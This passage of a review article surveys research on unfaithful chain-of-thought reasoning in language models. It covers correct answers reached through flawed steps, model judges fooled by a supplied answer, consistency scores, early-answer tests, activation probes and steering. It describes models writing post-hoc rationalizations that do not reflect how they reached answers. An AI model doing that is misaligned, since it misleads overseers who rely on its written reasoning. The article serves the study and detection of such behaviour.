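| Error | Example with a correct final answer |
|---|---|
| Jump in reasoning | Describes seven steps for a counting problem, carries out none of the calculations, and answers 245 |
| Logical error | Assumes without justification that a quadratic takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at three points, and gets the correct maximum of 17 |
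| Calculation error | Evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 (it is about 3.85), when the problem needs only the whole-number part, 3 |
| Conceptual error | Misreads the height of a tower of powers, whose last digit is 6 either way |

Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions where the model caught its own mistake. The cube-root example suggests that this took considerable judgment, since that error did not affect the answer either.

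Wang, Yang and colleagues drew up to 256 samples per problem and chose one solution, either the one a reward model scored highest or the highest-scored one among those with the answer that won a weighted vote. They also tried two step-by-step search methods. Automatic accuracy, which checks only final answers, and manual accuracy, which also requires sound reasoning, both generally rose with the number of samples. But manual accuracy was lower at every sample size, because some of the chosen solutions still reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

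The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's false positive rate, the share of its correct answers that had flawed solutions, was higher on harder benchmarks. Model size did not reliably predict this rate. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

That small Qwen model had a false positive rate of 16.0% on AIME, compared with 25.9% for a related model trained with a reward for final answers only. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward may be responsible. But the accuracies they report imply that 4 of the first model's 25 correct answers had flawed solutions, compared with 7 of 27 for the second, and a difference of three solutions could easily be due to chance.

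These rates do not measure how many of the agreeing chains are flawed, because each covers only one solution per problem. A reward model selected that solution for quality, so the other chains with the same answer may have been worse. When Wang, Yang and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any sample had the correct answer, the largest Qwen model's false positive rate on AIME was substantially higher. But this method adds problems on which correct answers may be rare, so it does not measure the agreeing chains either.

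### Rates in reasoning models

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) later introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model checks each chain of thought several times, so the score depends on which reasoning errors that model can catch.

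*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses a similar score, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker. Its small model, trained on final answers, produced at least one verified solution to 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. Counting only final answers raised the figure by 31.2 points, to 57.9%, so more than half of the problems the model seemed to solve had no verified solution.

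The same paper tested stronger models on 32 problems chosen to expose flawed solutions. The small model had answered each of them correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning. Because of this selection, the resulting rates are much higher than one would expect on ordinary problems. They appear here beside results from the other two studies:

| Models | Problems | Flawed solutions among correct answers |
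|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME | 4 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME | 2 of 69 |
| o4-mini | 32 selected problems | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 selected problems | 11 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 selected problems | 8 of 27 |
| GPT-5 | 32 selected problems | 4 of 29 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 physics questions | 24 of 154 with any false step, 2 of 154 with a failed argument |

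The DeepSeek result comes from a small additional check by Wang, Yang and colleagues, who graded only the write-up the model gives after its long reasoning. In both flawed cases, the reasoning was correct but the write-up was not. Many of the other write-ups left out so much that the annotators found them hard to verify, so the count of 2 flawed cases in 69 may be too low.

The most recent figures are from Yeadon and colleagues, who collected one solution per model to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They marked a solution as flawed if it made any false claim, even in passing. Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) had flawed reasoning. But in eight of these the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach, in seven the error concerned a side claim, and in seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the answer. The argument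 for the answer failed in only two, one of which was the violin question. This 16% can't be compared with the 16.0% for the small Qwen model, because the annotators in that case could overlook minor or corrected errors.

On these questions, frontier models of 2026 rarely reached a correct answer through an argument that didn't support it, but the count of flawed solutions is uncertain. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and a debate between two language models supplied a second set of labels. The two sets agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The paper also acknowledges that anyone who labels a solution knowing its answer is correct may miss subtle errors.

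### Models as judges of reasoning

Checking solutions by hand is slow, so most larger studies use a model as the judge. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o on 453 solutions that people had checked, and all three were poor at finding the false positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in the miracle-steps study, with an F1 score of 0.90 against expert labels. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that were right with the share of flawed solutions it caught.

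The eight judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested on the physics solutions struggled more. When the answer was correct, they separated flawed from clean reasoning with an average balanced accuracy of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of these judges were fairly weak models. Giving the judges the correct answer raised that average only to 0.60, although it helped them a lot on solutions with wrong answers, where a judge can detect the error by comparing the two answers.

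Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In over half the cases where a judge had previously located the exact error, it now passed the solution. A developer who gives a judge the majority answer as the reference risks the same failure whenever the majority is wrong.

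### Flawed steps and the origin of the answer

The false positive studies compare the written steps with the rules of mathematics or physics. They don't establish what determined each answer, and that probably varies among their examples. The solution that answers 245 without calculating anything is a strong candidate for rationalization, since nothing in its text leads to 245. But in the cube-root solution, the model computes 3.32 and takes the whole-number part, so the faulty step may well have produced the answer. The violin argument could also have led the model to "down", even though it concerned the wrong property.

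The solutions that passed are just as ambiguous, because a solution also passes if the model recalled the answer and then wrote a valid derivation. A false positive rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of rationalization.

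## Comparing the reasoning of samples that share an answer

Researchers can sample several chains that give the same answer and measure how similar their reasoning is, which takes less work than checking every solution step by step. This similarity is called conditional consistency. Measuring it requires no answer key, and it can differ between sets of chains even when each set has an answer entropy of 0.

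### A proposal awaiting its first results

Shukla and colleagues described a detailed version, called conditional reasoning stability, in July 2026. It is one part of their Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, which rates a solution to a school or competition mathematics problem from 0 to 100. The other parts cover whether the steps are valid, whether the answer follows from the reasoning and responds when the reasoning is edited, and how much the sampled answers agree. They intend the score to warn users about correct answers with invalid reasoning and to point to the earliest suspect step.

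The planned study will test the measure on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks with Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Mathematically qualified annotators will label 2,400 solutions. The study is preregistered, so the hypotheses, models and labelling rules are fixed before anyone sees the outcomes. A separate pilot on 100 problems is meant to check first that the software runs. The July 2026 version has no results from either, and it warns that the numbers in its illustration were assigned by hand, not observed. For now, readers can assess the measure only from its formula and the results of related methods.

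### From sampled chains to one number

The procedure starts with a set of sampled chains, sixteen in the planned study, drawn at a temperature above zero.

1. Keep the chains that end in the most common answer and discard the rest.
2. Split each chain into an ordered list of claims, and put numbers, units and variable names into a standard form.
3. Use an entailment model to score how far apart any two claims are.
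4. Align the claims of two chains in order, at the lowest total cost. An unmatched claim costs 1. Divide the total by the number of claims in the longer chain.
5. Average these distances over all pairs of chains and subtract the average from 1.

The distance between two claims c and c′ in step 3 is

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

where p(c ⇒ c′) is the entailment model's probability that c′ follows from c. Claims that follow from each other are about 0 apart, and unrelated or contradictory claims are about 1 apart. If only one follows from the other, the distance is about 0.5. For calculations, a symbolic check for equivalence comes first.

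With n chains, step 5 gives

D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

Suppose a clean chain contains two claims, that profit is price minus cost and that 55 − 40 = 15. A flawed chain has the same first claim, followed by the claims that 55 − 40 = 10 and that a \$5 adjustment brings the profit to \$15. The first claims match, so they add nothing to the total. The two subtractions contradict each other, which adds 1, and the adjustment has no counterpart in the clean chain, which adds another 1. Dividing this total of 2 by the three claims in the longer chain gives a distance of 2/3, or 0.67.

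Comparing claims with an embedding model would take less compute. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar wording or subject matter usually get similar lists. But contradictory claims can also get similar lists. For example, "55 − 40 = 15" and "55 − 40 = 10" differ in a single number, so an embedding model might score them as near-paraphrases. An entailment model can detect that neither follows from the other. Testing entailment in both directions also helps to catch omissions, because a claim with its justification implies the bare claim, but the bare claim doesn't imply the justification.

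This method takes more computation. Sixteen chains form 120 pairs, and if each chain has ten claims, scoring every pair of claims in both directions takes 24,000 runs of the entailment model. Shukla and colleagues chose DeBERTa-large, which is small by current standards, so the method is practical for an audit but slow for everyday use.

If only one chain supports the most common answer, there is no pair to compare and the formula divides by zero. Shukla and colleagues then set D to 0 and have the whole procedure abstain. Without the abstention, the 0 would look like complete disagreement between chains. With sixteen samples, this case arises only if all sixteen answers differ, which answer entropy would already reveal.

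### Why rationalized chains might differ more

Shukla and colleagues hypothesize that D catches rationalizations that answer entropy misses. The main reason to expect this is that a model that has settled on \$15 can write any steps that end there, so its reasoning can vary even when its answer doesn't. The reasoning can vary less when the model derives the answer, since each step has to follow from the question and the steps before it.

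But majority voting assumes nearly the opposite, that reaching the same answer in different ways is a reason for confidence in it. Under majority voting, the two ways of reaching 25 in the cycling problem count in favor of that answer, but they would lower D.

When a model's answer is fixed before it writes anything, its reasoning may also be the same in every sample. For example, it may reproduce the same textbook proof that √2 is irrational each time, so D would be close to 1. The hypothesis therefore seems most plausible for problems with few valid routes and no standard solution for the model to reproduce.

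The planned study may not show whether D detects rationalization. Its annotators will judge whether the reasoning is valid and whether the answer follows from it, but not whether the model had fixed the answer in advance. If low values of D coincide with invalid reasoning, the measure detects unsound reasoning. Showing that it also detects rationalization would take further evidence, for instance from edits to the reasoning.

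### Four samples that answer \$15

To see how the formula treats sound and unsound chains, suppose that the two sound chains, subtracting 40 from 55 and counting up from 40 to 55, are 0.4 apart. Suppose also that the unsound chain, with the invented adjustment, is 0.7 from the subtraction and 0.8 from the counting.

| Four chains, all ending in \$15 | Distances of the six pairs | Mean | D |
|---|---|---|---|
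| Two subtractions, two counting up | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Four copies of the flawed chain | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One subtraction, one counting up, two copies of the flawed chain | 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The measure does well on the mixed set, where D is lowest although all four answers agree. It fails on the repeated flawed chain, which gets a perfect score. The entirely sound set scores lower because it contains two methods, so no cutoff could pass it and still flag the four flawed copies.

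A single bad chain also has little effect on D in a larger sample. If fifteen of sixteen chains subtract correctly and one uses the adjustment, only 15 of the 120 pairs are 0.7 apart, and D is 0.91. Eight chains that subtract and eight that count up would score lower, at 0.79, even though all sixteen are sound.

D also doesn't include the chain that the user reads. Shukla and colleagues generate that chain separately at temperature zero and compute D from the other sixteen. If the user's chain contains the adjustment and the other sixteen are identical clean subtractions, D is 1, and only the other parts of their score could flag the chain. One remedy would be to measure each chain's average distance from the others. In the example with fifteen subtractions and one adjustment, that distance would be 0.7 for the flawed chain and about 0.05 for each of the rest.

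### Order, length and temperature

The alignment has to keep the claims in order, so chains that make the same claims in a different order are still some distance apart. For example, a problem might ask for the total price of three pens at \$2 and four pads at \$1. One chain calculates 3 × 2 = 6, then 4 × 1 = 4, then 6 + 4 = 10, and another does the pads before the pens. Only one of the two multiplications can be matched across the chains, and the unmatched claims add 2 to the distance. Dividing by three claims gives 0.67, the same distance as between the clean subtraction and the invented adjustment.

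Length has a similar effect. If one chain makes four claims and another makes ten, at least six claims have no match, so the distance is at least 0.6 even if all four claims in the shorter chain agree with claims in the longer one. A model that sometimes shows its full working and sometimes skips obvious steps would look unstable. False starts in long reasoning would make this worse unless they were removed before the comparison.

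Like answer entropy, D depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, D would be 1 for every question, however poor the reasoning. Higher temperatures produce more varied wording and more routes to the answer, which usually lowers D. A cutoff chosen at one temperature may therefore not suit another. It would be safer to compare a question's D with values from the same model on similar questions, sampled with the same settings.

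### Allowing for more than one valid method

Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two distinct proofs can support the same answer, so they say the comparison must use normalized claims or proof obligations, not surface wording. A proof obligation is something an argument must establish to be complete. Subtraction and counting up must both establish that the gap between 40 and 55 is 15, so they would match on that obligation. The flawed chain puts the gap at 10 and never justifies the extra \$5.

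This works well for one subtraction, but harder problems don't come with a list of obligations. The usual proof that √2 is irrational shows that a fraction in lowest terms equal to √2 would need an even numerator and an even denominator. Another proof counts how often 2 divides each side of p² = 2q². Both proofs are complete, but they have little in common after that equation. Someone would have to decide which obligations matter before comparing them, which takes much of the mathematical judgment the measure was meant to replace.

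Another option is to group chains by method and compute D only within groups. The first set in the table would then score 1, because the difference between its two valid methods would no longer affect the score. But the two copies of the flawed chain would form their own group, so the third set would also score 1, and the measure would no longer flag it. Grouping would still save work when the chains in a group are nearly identical, since a person or program checking steps would need to check only one of them.

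A third option is to count only contradictions. Subtraction and counting up don't contradict each other, so their distance would fall to 0. If the other distances stayed the same, the first set would score 1 and the third 0.50. But this measure would miss a chain that asserts \$15 without any working, because such a chain contradicts nothing. None of these changes helps with four copies of one bad argument, because the copies don't differ.

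### Tested measures that predict wrong answers

Researchers have tested several related measures, mostly for how well they predict wrong answers. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) compare a main response, generated at temperature 0, with five others sampled at temperature 1. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model first reduces each response's chain of reasoning to the steps that lead to its answer. An entailment model then estimates how strongly each step of the main chain contradicts each of the other chains, and steps that matter more to the main answer get more weight.

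Their full detector, called RACE, adds this to a score for the spread of the answers, a score for how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers, and an estimate of how much of the original reasoning was speculative. These are AUROC values for detecting wrong answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Signal | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | GLM-Z1 9B | QwQ 32B |
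|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.782 |
| Consistency of the full reasoning | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.656 | 0.581 | 0.663 |
| Consistency of the extracted steps | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| All four RACE signals | 0.776 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.810 |

For all five models, comparing the extracted steps worked slightly better than comparing the answers. Comparing the full reasoning worked much worse, which supports the worry about long chains with false starts. Any practical version of conditional consistency for reasoning models would probably need a similar extraction step. But a model that looks for steps leading to a given answer may leave out signs that the reasoning didn't lead there.

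These results don't show what happens among chains that share an answer, because Wang, Su and colleagues included samples with different answers, which naturally contradict each other. Their paper gives one example of the pattern that interests Shukla and colleagues, in which three of four responses answer "New York City" but reach it through different and often inaccurate claims. As in the entropy studies, though, flagging those three chains would count as a mistake if "New York City" were correct.

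Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use explanations differently. For a multiple-choice question q, they sample five explanations and ask the model how likely each is to follow from the question. They then give the model each explanation eₙ and record the probability it assigns to every option. Their confidence in option a is a weighted average:

confidence(a) = Σₙ wₙ p(a | q, eₙ)

The weights wₙ are the plausibility estimates, scaled to add up to 1. Across five sets of questions, this method separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.859 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.801 for counting how often each answer came up among sampled chains. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the gain was much smaller, from 0.789 to 0.800.

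Judging the explanations contributed little of this. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Becker and Soatto removed the explanation weights and the option probabilities one at a time. The AUROC values they report average 0.81 with both, 0.81 with all explanations weighted equally, and 0.77 without the option probabilities.

The "stable explanations" method counts an explanation as stable if it leads the model to a definite answer, and it never compares one explanation with another. A model that answers \$15 whatever explanation it is given would get a confidence of 1, the highest score, although a test for rationalization should flag that behavior.

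Becker and Soatto also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write explanations for answers they supplied, some correct and some incorrect. All of these explanations are rationalizations, because the answer came first. The probability the model gave to the text hardly distinguished explanations of correct answers from explanations of incorrect ones. The plausibility estimates did better, with a distinct group of low values among the explanations of incorrect answers. These estimates evidently reflect signs that an answer is wrong, but a rationalization of a correct answer can still look plausible.

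### Consistency and dependence on the reasoning

The most relevant experiment compares consistency with a measure of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask a model to list the sub-questions it needs to answer, answer each one, and link them into a graph. They repeat this ten times per question. They measure the distance between two graphs by how much editing it takes to turn one into the other, using BERT embeddings to judge how similar the statements are.

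They compared the resulting uncertainty with a faithfulness score based on early answering, in which the model has to answer before its reasoning is complete. If the answer depends on the full reasoning, faithfulness is high. Da and colleagues expect a good uncertainty measure to be lower when faithfulness is higher, which means a negative correlation. These are the correlations on GSM8K:

| Comparison of explanations | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4 |
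|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph distance | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Step-by-step entailment | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Entailment between whole explanations | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

As measured by entailment between whole explanations, explanations from four of the five models varied more where the answer depended more on the reasoning. This is the opposite of what the rationalization hypothesis predicts. The correlation is strong for the DeepSeek model.

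Problem difficulty could explain this. On an easy problem, a model may know the answer from the start and write the same standard solution every time, so the answer depends little on the reasoning and the reasoning varies little across samples. On a harder problem, the model has to work through the steps and may do so differently each time. If this is common, high conditional consistency would often occur when the reasoning did little to determine the answer. Da and colleagues did not test this explanation.

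The row for step-by-step entailment is probably closer to the proposal by Shukla and colleagues, which also compares individual claims. All five correlations in that row have the expected sign, but four are weak. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same method gave correlations between −0.07 and 0.08 for four models and −0.22 for the DeepSeek model. These results are weak evidence that the method would work as a detector, although none of the measurements was restricted to explanations that share an answer.

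Da and colleagues' graph method has the strongest negative correlation in six of the ten combinations of model and benchmark shown for GSM8K and BoolQ, though they say it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Their uncertainty score is the variance of the distances between explanations rather than the average. If the explanations all differed from one another by the same large amount, the method would therefore rate the model as fairly certain.

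Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report a more pessimistic result in *When Shallow Wins*. They classify only 18.4% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as products of stable, faithful reasoning, and attribute the other 81.6% to computationally inconsistent pathways. The split relies on new metrics they introduced, so the 81.6% can't be read as a rate of flawed solutions or of rationalization. They also use "silent failures" to mean confident answers that are wrong, which is not how Shukla and colleagues use the term.

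### Checking a model against its own outputs

Consistency tests can also use new questions instead of repeated samples. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang et al., 2024) defines two kinds of consistency. Hypothetical consistency means that a model can correctly predict what it would output in another context. Compositional consistency means that a model's final answer stays the same when its own answers replace the intermediate steps. If a model answers 55 for 20 + 35, it should give the same result for (20 + 35) − 40 as for 55 − 40. Several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on both.

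A compositional failure shows that the model's steps and its final answer are inconsistent, which is a problem even if every sample agrees. Passing is less informative, because a model with strong arithmetic could pass every such test and still have chosen its answer before writing the explanation.

Reasoning models allow another comparison within a single response, because they often write a long working text followed by a shorter explanation for the user. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the two match. They count three kinds of failure:

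| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-disagreement | The working reaches one answer and the response gives another |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Both give the same answer, but the explanation doesn't match the working |
| Withholding | A cue in the prompt influenced the answer, and the model doesn't mention it |

In one example of the second kind, the model writes in its working that its result isn't among the options and may be a miscalculation, then presents option A as the correct answer in its explanation. Yang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in all eight models they tested, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Two of the smallest also had self-disagreement rates above 30%.

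These rates apply only to cases where the model's answer had already changed after a change of setting or an added cue, so they are likely to be higher than in ordinary use. Some of those cases are also doubtful. In one published example, the judge counted the answer as changed even though the response without a cue had reached its length limit before giving any answer. The judge's instructions for the second kind of failure also mention that the model may have guessed and then rationalized, which could make the judge more likely to find rationalization.

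The comparison treats the working text as a record of how the model decided. That helps when the model openly admits in its working that it guessed. But if the model chose its answer first and wrote the working to fit, an accurate summary of that working would pass the test. The test also has less evidence when the working is short. Telling Qwen3-8B to stay within a token budget cut the working from 78% to 33% of the response, and the model mentioned influential cues less often.

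*RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning and answer take a coherent position and whether the reasoning influences the answer. Across twelve open reasoning models and seven tasks, it classifies 49.7% of outputs as unfaithful. Most of these failed the coherence test, and the failures were concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code. The benchmark deliberately interferes with the models' reasoning, so the 49.7% figure does not estimate how often undisturbed responses are unfaithful.

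## Testing whether the answer was fixed before the reasoning

If a model has effectively fixed its answer before it reasons, it should give the same answer without reasoning. Researchers can therefore ask for the answer early, or look for signs of it in the model's internal state before the first word of reasoning. Both approaches can be used even when the sampled answers agree.

### Early answering and truncation

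In early answering, a tester tells the model to reply with only the answer, then compares this reply with the answer the model gives after a full chain of reasoning. In truncation, the tester cuts the chain at each point in turn, gives the model the part before the cut, asks for an answer, and compares it with the full-chain answer.

Cutting the flawed chain from the profit example after "55 − 40 = 10" removes the \$5 adjustment. If the model then answers \$10, the adjustment probably helped to produce the \$15. If it still answers \$15, it didn't need the adjustment, and the written \$10 didn't determine its answer.

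Both tests come from Lanham and colleagues, who ran them in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They sampled 100 chains per question on eight multiple-choice tasks and cut each chain before its first sentence and then after every sentence. The chains averaged four sentences.

To summarize the results, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against the fraction of the reasoning it had seen, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the model gives its original answer wherever the reasoning is cut off, and it grows as the answer depends more on later sentences.

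| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
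| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the last three tasks. The accuracy gain from reasoning is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on the chain. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was the second largest, so the chains must have changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as they changed wrong answers to right ones.

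Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the chains, and the tasks ranked in nearly the same order. They ran two more tests to check whether the chain helps in a way that readers can't see. In the first, they replaced the chain with a string of ellipses, in case the model only needed extra computation before answering. The ellipses didn't improve accuracy. In the second, they had a model reword the chain without seeing the question, in case the original wording carried a hidden code. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks.

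Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning. Lanham and colleagues then tested addition problems and controlled the difficulty by varying how many numbers the model had to add. Larger models changed their answers less often, and models of every size changed them less often on easier sums. This supports their suggestion that a model relies on written steps mainly when it can't do the task without them.

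They don't equate post-hoc reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, and claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when it isn't post-hoc. They also had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't check whether any of their tests gave correct results.

### Matching answers on easy questions

A matching early answer is weak evidence of rationalization when the question is easy. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with reasoning and 96% without, so it was right both times on at least 92% of questions. Two right answers to a multiple-choice question always match, so agreement would have been at least 92% even if the model had relied on its written reasoning every time. On AQuA, the accuracies were 28% and 43%, which don't guarantee any agreement, so a match there is more informative.

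A match shows that the model could reach the answer without the chain, but the model may still have used the chain when it had one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, often followed a misleading chain on questions they could usually answer without one. The models had to say whether sentences about history contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. On 50 questions that each model had answered correctly, replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed between 2% and 14% of the answers, depending on the model, while replacing it with a misleading chain changed between 52% and 78%.

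Mismatches can also be misleading. Telling the model to give only the answer may change how it processes the question, and a program that misreads either answer will record a difference that isn't there.

### Early answers with 1, 5 and 20 samples

In January 2026, Mehta used early answering to test whether drawing more samples makes reasoning more faithful. Mehta drew sets of 1, 5 and 20 chains at temperature 0.7 for each of 100 GSM8K problems. For each chain, Mehta asked the model separately for only the numeric answer at temperature zero, then scored the chain 1 if its answer differed from that one and 0 if they matched.

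| Model | Accuracy of the vote with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Average faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Something in the experiment itself must have differed between the conditions for Claude's score to jump from 0.27 to 0.89. Mehta attributes the jump to overthinking, in which generating several reasoning paths makes the model second-guess its correct first answers. But the model writes each chain separately from the same prompt, without seeing the other chains or knowing how many there will be, so a chain's expected score is the same whether it is the only one or one of twenty. Chance can't explain the jump either, because 0.62 is more than ten times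 its standard error (about 0.05 with 100 problems).

The scores suggest a problem with the early answers. With one chain per problem, Claude's chains were right 78% of the time and matched the early answer 73% of the time, so the early answer was right on at least 51% of the problems. With five chains, only 11% matched. If the individual chains were about as accurate as the vote, the early answer could then have been right at most 37% of the time, counting the 11% that matched and the 26% where the chain was wrong. But the early answer's accuracy should not depend on the number of chains, because it comes from the same question at temperature zero. Many of the early-answer replies may have been empty, or the program may have failed to read them. The published scoring rule would count either failure as faithfulness.

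Claude's 78% accuracy is also suspiciously low for grade-school problems, given that DeepSeek solved 98% of the same set. Mehta limited each chain to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some off before the answer. If the program found no standard answer format, it took the last number in the response, so it could have read "a profit of \$15 on the \$40 item" as 40. An error like this lowers the accuracy and raises the faithfulness score.

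Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, and an average of 0.891 is impossible over 500 chains that each score 0 or 1. The 95% interval around Claude's first score runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 yes-or-no results would give roughly 0.18 to 0.36. The paper also reports 26 model calls per problem, which covers the 1 + 5 + 20 chains but leaves none for the early answers.

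The DeepSeek results may still be informative. DeepSeek's voted answers were almost always right, so where a chain and an early answer differed, the early answer was usually wrong. If the program parsed the early answers correctly, DeepSeek needed its written steps on about half of these problems. It could do without them on the other half, but may still have used them.

### Finding the answer in a model's activations

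Early answering changes the model's task, but an experimenter can use a probe to look for the answer during an ordinary run. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The experimenter fits the weights on examples where the outcome is already known.

Cox and colleagues built a particularly simple one. They used four tasks with two possible answers, and took the activations x at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". On 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

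w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, the score measures how closely the activations x point in the "yes" direction w, using the cosine of the angle between them. The probe uses only activations from before the reasoning, so if it predicts the final answer well, those activations already contained some information about that answer.

On 500 new questions per task, the AUROC in all five models was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and at least 0.993 for judging whether an action is socially acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of sentences about sports, and from 0.69 to 0.88 for short logic puzzles. Reasoning improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, so it makes sense that the answer was harder to predict there.

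The probe detected something about the answer the model was going to give, including its mistakes, and not just which answer was correct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, a perfect detector of the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of at most about 0.80.

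A poor probe result doesn't show that the model needed its reasoning. On the logic puzzles, replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of the answers in any of the five models. The models may have worked out the answer after the point where the probe looked, or represented it in a way that a linear probe can't read. (Cox and colleagues tried this replacement only on questions the models had got right, so it probably understates how much the reasoning helped.)

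### Steering the model toward the other answer

Finding an answer in a model's activations doesn't show that the answer influences the model's output. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. At the end of the reasoning, a probe could usually recover which option the hint had pointed to, even when the model had chosen a different one.

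Steering tests for that influence. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its response:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". They steered the model on questions it had answered correctly, increasing the strength until the output became unreadable. For comparison, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. If steering only damaged the model's reasoning, both kinds of steering should have changed the answer about equally often.

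Steering along w changed more answers than steering in a random direction for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the biggest models. In one example, a model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. The false premise supports the new answer, as one would expect from a rationalization.

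In other cases, steering changed the answer but left the reasoning correct. One steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue from such cases that steering doesn't act only by changing the written reasoning. But they also steered the model while it was writing the final answer, which may simply have made the word "No" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate the two effects.

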